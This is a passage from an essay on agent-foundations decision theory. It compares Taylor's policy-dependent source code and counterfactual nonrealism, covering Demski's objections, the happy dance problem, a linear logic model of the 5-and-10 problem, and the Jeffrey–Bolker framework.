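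There may be no general answer. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, argue that what people hold fixed varies so much with context that the dispute over whether to hold fixed the laws or the past rests on a mistake. Someone in New York can truly say "if we were at Wimbledon right now, we'd be enjoying the tennis". This assumes a past in which they travelled there. If everything up to the last second had stayed the same, they would be bewildered by suddenly being in London, not enjoying the tennis. If this is right, ordinary counterfactual talk doesn't determine which past Taylor's agent should imagine, and a decision theory needs other grounds for choosing one.

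Chris Leong favours imagining a different choice together with everything it implies. In *Decisions*, Leong assumes that each state of a person's brain leads to only one choice, so a different choice requires a different brain state and a different past. People can usually ignore this, but not in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is perfect, the agent gets $1 million in the consistent world where it takes only the closed box, and $1,000 in the one where it takes both. Leong imagines someone outside both worlds picking the better one.

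Once the choice changes some of the past, Leong sees no obvious way to decide where to stop, and so prefers to change all of it until someone finds a better theory. Leong acknowledges that this makes it harder to see whether a comparison between two options is fair than it would be with a fixed past, because the agent may be facing different problems in the two worlds. Leong also leaves open how to construct the worlds in general. In Newcomb's problem, they can be constructed from the description of the predictor, but Taylor's robot problem has no similar description.

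### Unusual worlds and exception selves

Demski's main objection is that the comparison can be unfair and lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which always pays $10, and going right, which pays $5. After many rounds, it has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite this experience. The most probable world containing such a program may be very unlike the real one. Perhaps agents that get this simple choice wrong mostly exist in worlds where the choice hardly ever comes up and going right usually pays $100.

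If going right pays $100 with probability p in those worlds and $5 otherwise, its expected payoff is 5 + 95p dollars. That exceeds $10 when p is above 5/95, or about 5.3%. The agent then goes right and gets $5 instead of $10.

Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are no better, because it is also strange to suppose that a program known to maximise its payoff would choose the worse option. If an agent goes right, it is more reasonable to conclude that it isn't a pure optimiser. So an agent that decides to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to find that its code isn't a pure optimiser's.

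Demski thought this missed the point, because whether a very different world is better or worse than the real one doesn't seem relevant to choosing between left and right. To show how the problem might persist, Demski described a series of "exception selves". The Nth exception self is hard-coded to go right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose the worlds that produce these agents vary widely, and 10% of them offer far more than anyone could get in the real world. By about N = 10, the agent should expect to find an exception self in one of these very good worlds.

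When the agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, that exception self would go right. Turning right then looks excellent to the real agent too, because it would mean being the lucky agent in the good world. The real agent therefore goes right until its share rises above a tenth again, and never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. With these payoffs, it averages about $9.50 a round instead of $10.

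Demski said that this argument played "fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason. One weak point is that each time the agent gets only $5, that should count as evidence against the good worlds. The pattern can continue only if another good world always fits the agent's experience so far. The simpler, single-choice version of the objection doesn't need this assumption.

In a fuller answer, Taylor distinguished two meanings of an agent's utility function, the measure of what it wants. One is U, the agent's own idea of what it is maximising. The other is whatever function would explain its actual behaviour. Suppose U favours going left, and the agent considers going right on the tenth turn. In that imagined case, either going right maximises U after all, the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. Anyone using logical counterfactuals must accept the first possibility,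 which Taylor considered the strangest.

Demski thought this made sense but still expected the proposal to fail because of the original problem. That seems right. Taylor's answer makes it more plausible that an agent that goes right has a different program, but it doesn't explain why the riches of that agent's world should count in favour of going right. Demski's chess example suggests they shouldn't, for the same reason that a player shouldn't judge a move by what it would reveal about the player's sanity.

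Koppel's A′ would solve the repeated choice. If the robot imagines changing one instruction and keeps everything else it has learned about the world, going right still pays $5. But A′ is the kind of special case that the troll punishes. Imagining the most probable program that takes the action may work better on Troll Bridge, where that program could well cross for good reasons, but the agent would then be considering the unusual worlds again. Taylor didn't propose a rule that handles both problems.

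### The likeness to the smoking lesion

Taylor recognised that odd decisions would count as evidence of an odd origin, and compared this to the smoking lesion, a standard problem for EDT. In that problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking has to decide whether to smoke. A causal reasoner smokes. On the usual account, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although some philosophers argue that an EDT agent that already knows its own urges would smoke.

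Taylor expected her view to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat "what sort of agent I am" as a consequence of one's policy. In Demski's repeated choice, going right is good news about the agent's world, much as smoking is bad news about the smoker's genes in the smoking lesion problem. She thought a fresh analysis of that problem might help, but wasn't sure she had the right concepts for it.

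Demski later offered such an analysis in *Coherent Care*, an essay that doesn't discuss Taylor's proposal, by asking whether an agent can consistently be in the problem. If everyone follows causal decision theory, everyone who enjoys smoking smokes, with or without the lesion, and the supposed correlation disappears. If only this agent follows it, the statistics about other people don't apply to this agent. In both cases, a causal reasoner that understands itself can't believe the problem as described.

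Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a function that takes a way of making decisions and returns what happens. A problem is "calibrated" for an agent if the probabilities the agent receives match what happens when that agent faces it. Criticising an agent for doing badly makes little sense if its beliefs were wrong from the start or if it could never face the situation.

Some problems rule out a situation without giving the agent false beliefs. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An agent that would do so never sees the large box empty. Demski considers this problem well-defined because we can work out what happens to any agent in it. Similarly, if the reports of its code are accurate, a version of Taylor's robot with the policy "take Y on seeing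 'A'" never sees "A", so that policy can't be faulted for taking Y in that situation.

David Lewis rejected this kind of restriction, arguing that decision theory should also advise people who lack full self-knowledge. Demski replies that someone designing an agent has no reason to build in that flaw, but accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances. Calibration would rule out the mistake in the repeated choice, because an agent that regularly goes right and gets $5 can't be calibrated while it expects $100. But an agent that has to learn may stay miscalibrated. Demski notes that an agent has little evidence about the results of actions it rarely takes, so a bad prior can keep it wrong about them.

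## Why did Taylor move back towards counterfactual nonrealism?

The other alternative in Taylor's 2020 post is counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is only the series of actions the agent takes and observations it gets, with no fact about what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. The agent doesn't have to imagine a different program.

Under this view, an agent makes its decisions without counterfactuals but can still use ordinary conditionals. Taylor illustrated the difference in a comment with a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is an ordinary conditional, and anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept it. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and much more doubtful.

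While the robot is undecided, it can consider what follows from "I take X" and from "I take Y", and choose the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. These are material conditionals, so once the robot has worked out that A returns X, every conditional that begins "if I take Y" is trivially true and uninformative. But its memory that Y was open to it is still accurate in a sense, because at the time it didn't know which action it would take. Taylor said that on this view "free will" is just this uncertainty, combined with the agent's belief that it controls what it does.

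### Deciding by implication

Taylor had already built a decision theory on this idea, called subjective implication decision theory. The agent believes that it runs on a computer, C, so that its actions always match C's. In the 5-and-10 problem, it reasons as follows:

1. If I choose the $10 bill, C chooses the $10 bill.
2. C controls what happens to the bills, so if C chooses the $10 bill, I end up with it.
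3. So if I choose the $10 bill, I get $10.

The same steps show that choosing the $5 bill brings $5, so the agent takes the $10.

In Taylor's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second computer, C′, starts in the same state as C and follows the same rules. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. A causal reasoner would defect. Taylor's agent infers that C′ makes the same choice it does, so it compares 10 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. It never has to suppose that a fixed computation returns a different result. Taylor considered this a major advance on timeless decision theory, which requires an agent to "intervene on a logical fact".

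But an action can imply a fact without influencing it, as a problem called XOR blackmail shows. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the agent's house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. Termites would cost far more than $1,000. Once the letter has arrived, paying implies that the house has no termites, so Taylor's agent pays, as she confirmed when a commenter asked, even though paying doesn't remove termites. An agent that always pays gets the letter only when its house has no termites, and loses $1,000 each time. EDT has the same weakness, and Taylor said she was no longer clear how EDT and TDT differ, except that EDT can have trouble when it is sure of its own action.

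Proof-based UDT, the family of theories that includes Slepnev's and Benson-Tilsen's agents, is a close relative. Despite its name, it searches for proofs about actions rather than whole policies, in the form "if I take this action, I get at least this much". Leong objected that these can't quite be material conditionals, since anything follows from a false "if" part, and said the algorithm has limits that prevent this. Taylor replied that the sentences are material conditionals. Both points seem right, since the agent uses material conditionals but decides well only if something keeps the spurious ones out.

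Subjective implication decision theory needs the same protection. Taylor added a note to her post saying that the theory has spurious counterfactuals by default and can avoid them with the chicken rule. She thought nonrealism probably needs that rule, and she agreed with Demski that this makes Troll Bridge a problem for nonrealism.

### Why Taylor first preferred the other view

Taylor's main complaint about nonrealism in the 2020 post was that it makes global accounting difficult. Suppose a robot takes the $5 bill and two people judge its choice. One knows only the rules of the game, and concludes that the robot chose badly because it would have got $10 by taking the $10 bill. The other has also run the robot's program and knows that it returns "take the $5". For this judge, "if the robot takes the $10 bill, it gets $10" is true, but so is "if the robot takes the $10 bill, it gets nothing",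 so the conditionals give no reason to criticise the robot.

One commenter denied that this amounts to serious relativism, because the judge who knows more is "more right". But here extra knowledge makes the verdict worse, since the better-informed judge is the one who can't say what was wrong with taking the $5.

In an earlier discussion, Taylor had argued that whether a choice is settled depends on one's standpoint. She compared this to special relativity, where two observers can disagree about how fast something is moving without either being mistaken. A critic answered that if determinism is true, the choice was settled all along, and anyone who thought otherwise was wrong. Even if Taylor is right, her comparison only defends the agent's reasoning while it decides, and doesn't give two people judging the choice later a common standard.

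The other problem was dynamic inconsistency. In counterfactual mugging, Taylor's agent would choose to pay if it decided before the toss. After the coin lands heads, the only relevant conditionals are "if I pay, I lose money" and "if I don't, I lose nothing", so it refuses, as a TDT agent does. Taylor suspected that the solution was to stop treating an agent as having a single, linear lifetime, but she hadn't developed this idea. Policy-dependent source code seemed to solve both problems, because under it an agent compares whole policies without first updating, and there are facts about what would have happened under a different policy.

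### The happy dance problem

Demski had also moved somewhat away from nonrealism, but thought Taylor had criticised the wrong version of it. In Demski's view, the happy dance problem shows that agents should not condition on material conditionals.

An agent may receive some money, and if it does, it can do an embarrassing happy dance. Say the money is worth $1,000 and the embarrassment costs $100. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance of no money, 40% of money and a dance, and 10% of money without a dance. It wants to decide in advance, so it conditions on each of two possible rules:

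- "If I get the money, I dance" rules out money without a dance. The chance of money is then 0.4/0.9, and the expected value is 4/9 × $900 = $400.
- "If I get the money, I don't dance" rules out money with a dance. The chance of money is then 0.1/0.6, and the expected value is 1/6 × $1,000, or about $167.

The agent decides to dance, although dancing can only cost it $100. The calculation goes wrong because a material conditional is true whenever there is no money, so ruling out the likelier way of having money makes having money look less likely.

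Taylor replied that a nonrealist agent should already have updated on getting the money by the time it considers dancing, as in timeless decision theory. It then compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski accepted that this removes the problem, because after the update "if I get the money, I dance" means the same as "I dance". The problem therefore matters only for updateless agents. This seems a good defence of nonrealism as Taylor described it, but it commits nonrealists to updating, and so to refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging.

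An updateless agent could condition on its program instead, using a sentence such as "my program returns 'dance' when its input is 'money'". Demski thought a nonrealist couldn't do this, because such a sentence can be true or false even when no money arrives, and so seems to state a fact about what the agent would have done. Taylor answered that it is an ordinary mathematical fact about what a program returns for a given input, and that she objected only to supposing that such facts were different. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem.

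Demski preferred to replace material conditionals with conditional probabilities, and to treat these as basic instead of defining them as a ratio of other probabilities. Demski claimed that an EDT-like agent could then handle both the 5-and-10 problem and Troll Bridge.

### The 5-and-10 problem in linear logic

Later in 2020, Taylor used linear logic to state nonrealism more precisely. In linear logic, a step uses up its premises, whereas ordinary logic allows a premise to be reused freely. The rule "$1 → CandyBar" describes a vending machine that takes a dollar and gives a candy bar. The machine may also offer "$1 → Gumball", but a customer with one dollar can use only one of the two rules. The symbol ⊗ means having both things at once, so "$5 ⊗ $10" means having both a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

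Taylor's model of the 5-and-10 problem has four rules. M is the agent's program, and Ret(M, "Five") means that M returns "Five".

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TakeFive | Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive | The agent can go from the start to the end by taking the $5 |
| TakeTen | Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen | The agent can go from the start to the end by taking the $10 |
| MachineFive | ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five") | If the agent took the $5, M returns "Five" |
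| MachineTen | ITookTen → Ret(M, "Ten") | If the agent took the $10, M returns "Ten" |

ITookFive and ITookTen are records of what the agent did. These records, and facts about what M returns, follow ordinary logic, so the agent can use them any number of times.

The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to End with as much money as possible. A proof in this system is also a plan, because each step corresponds to something the agent can do. The best one goes like this:

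1. The agent has Start.
2. It uses TakeTen. Start is gone, and the agent has End, $10 and ITookTen.
3. It uses MachineTen on ITookTen and gets Ret(M, "Ten"). It now knows what its program returns.

The agent can't also use TakeFive, because that rule needs Start as well. So the logic never contains facts about both what happens if the agent takes $5 and what happens if it takes $10. But before acting, the agent can write a correct plan that uses either rule. Taylor compared the logic to a territory, which has only one course of events, and the proof system to a map, which can show more routes than anyone will take.

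MachineFive and MachineTen each need a record that the agent gets only by acting, so the agent can't use them to find out in advance what it will do. If it could, it might do the opposite and contradict M. M also can't have a fixed deadline, because the agent could then run M until the deadline and learn the answer before choosing. The model keeps both options open by assuming that the agent can't apply the fact "my program is M" until it has acted. Taylor argued that this assumption is reasonable partly because M gets harder to predict the longer it takes to decide.

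Suppose the agent became certain, before choosing, that M returns "Five". It could then plan to take the $10, use MachineTen to derive Ret(M, "Ten"), and reach a contradiction, from which it could prove anything, including that it gets $1,000,000. An agent that wants the highest payoff it can prove would therefore take the $10, so its certainty that it would take the $5 would have been wrong. Taylor described this as essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution. It has the same effect as the chicken rule, so the agent presumably has the same trouble on Troll Bridge.

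### What linear logic adds

Since that solution was already known, Demski asked what linear logic added. Others had hoped that allowing each premise to be used only once would directly block spurious reasoning, but Demski thought this restriction could even do harm. If an agent can use "my program takes one box" only once, it can't apply that fact to both its own choice and Omega's prediction. Taylor's model avoids this problem only because facts about M's output follow ordinary logic.

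Taylor answered that CDT and EDT have trouble with the 5-and-10 problem even without spurious counterfactuals, and that TDT and UDT haven't been fully formalized. She also compared her model with modal UDT, a form of proof-based UDT. Hers doesn't need an infinite search for proofs, handles multi-step decisions more elegantly, and works for an agent that doesn't know its own program, though such an agent would miss any connections that depend on the program. She thought the main philosophical advantage of her model was that each step has a natural justification, whereas modal UDT assumes that an agent should search for material conditionals.

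Leong was not convinced that passing this test meant much. The 5-and-10 problem catches systems that use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one, so Leong expected almost any other design to pass. Taylor replied that spurious counterfactuals weren't her main concern. She wanted an exact framework in which an agent has choices and also believes those choices match the output of a particular program, and the model does provide one. She contrasted this with CDT by imagining a demon that destroys the universe if anything violates the laws of physics. The demon shouldn't affect anyone's decisions, but a CDT agent evaluates actions by imagining physically impossible interventions, so it would expect those interventions to destroy the universe.

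### The change of mind

At the end of her discussion of the model, Taylor wrote that she had become less worried about the problems with nonrealism, including global accounting, and more worried about policy-dependent source code. She said the latter view works only if the agent's environment consists of many deterministic universes instead of one. She had therefore moved towards nonrealism, but was "still not confident".

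She gave a similar verdict years later in a comment on Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), which lists how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals as one of seven unsolved problems. Another commenter had recommended Taylor's work on linear logic. Taylor replied, in late March 2024 or later, that she still endorsed that work. But she said, without explaining why, that she thought policy-dependent source code "works less well" than she had believed in 2020.

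Needing many universes is a drawback because the robot began with only one. It studied physics and found a world whose laws and history produce program A. For the robot to have had program B, some other universe must produce B, and the robot's physics doesn't determine which universe that is or what else it contains. This gap causes the difficulties about choosing a replacement program and changing the past. The linear logic model needs only one universe and one program, because the agent's options are different plans for the same starting point.

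The drawback is smaller for an agent that is still uncertain about physics, because its prior already covers many possible universes. UDT relies on such a prior anyway. But the agent then compares policies by how well agents do in universes it may have good evidence against, which is how Demski's agent came to prefer the $5 in the repeated choice.

Linear logic doesn't clearly solve global accounting either. A later judge can return to Start, see that a plan for $10 was available, and criticise a robot that took $5, but only by leaving out the fact that M returns "Five". If the judge includes that fact, taking the $10 leads to a contradiction, from which the judge can prove any payoff. So the verdict still depends on which facts the judge uses. Taylor claimed only to be less worried about the problem.

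### Leaving out what the agent considers impossible

In February 2025, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein proposed "subjective naturalism", a set of requirements that fit well with Taylor's aims. Under these requirements, a model of an agent's decisions should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself, and shouldn't force the agent to evaluate anything it considers impossible.

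They argue that the statistician Leonard Savage's classic framework fails on both counts. Savage treats an act as a function from states of the world to consequences. The agent has probabilities for the states but not for its own acts, and it must rank every possible function, including one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if the agent is sure nothing it does could have those effects.

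Herrmann and colleagues prefer a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It puts "it rains" and "I take the $10" in a single collection of propositions, and the agent has a probability for each. The value of a proposition A is

U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

where P(A) is its probability and v(A) is the total value of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability. If an agent thinks it 80% likely that it will take the $10, then v is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and U is 8/0.8 = 10. For the $5, v is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and U is 1/0.2 = 5. The formula would give 0/0 for an action with zero probability, but the framework excludes such actions from the start.

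For Taylor's robot, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework works much as nonrealism does. Both actions have a value while the robot is undecided, but once it is certain that it takes X, "I take Y" has no value. Policy-dependent source code still lets the robot consider Y after that point, by supposing that its program and whatever produced it were different. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework can also represent "I take Y and my program is B", but only for an agent that still thinks its program might be B.

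An agent can also use the framework to follow EDT, or to follow CDT if it changes how it calculates the effects of an action. Herrmann and colleagues don't claim that the framework solves every problem about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Herrmann thinks it needs additions to represent how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something, whereas Taylor's nonrealist agent simply believes that it controls its own actions.
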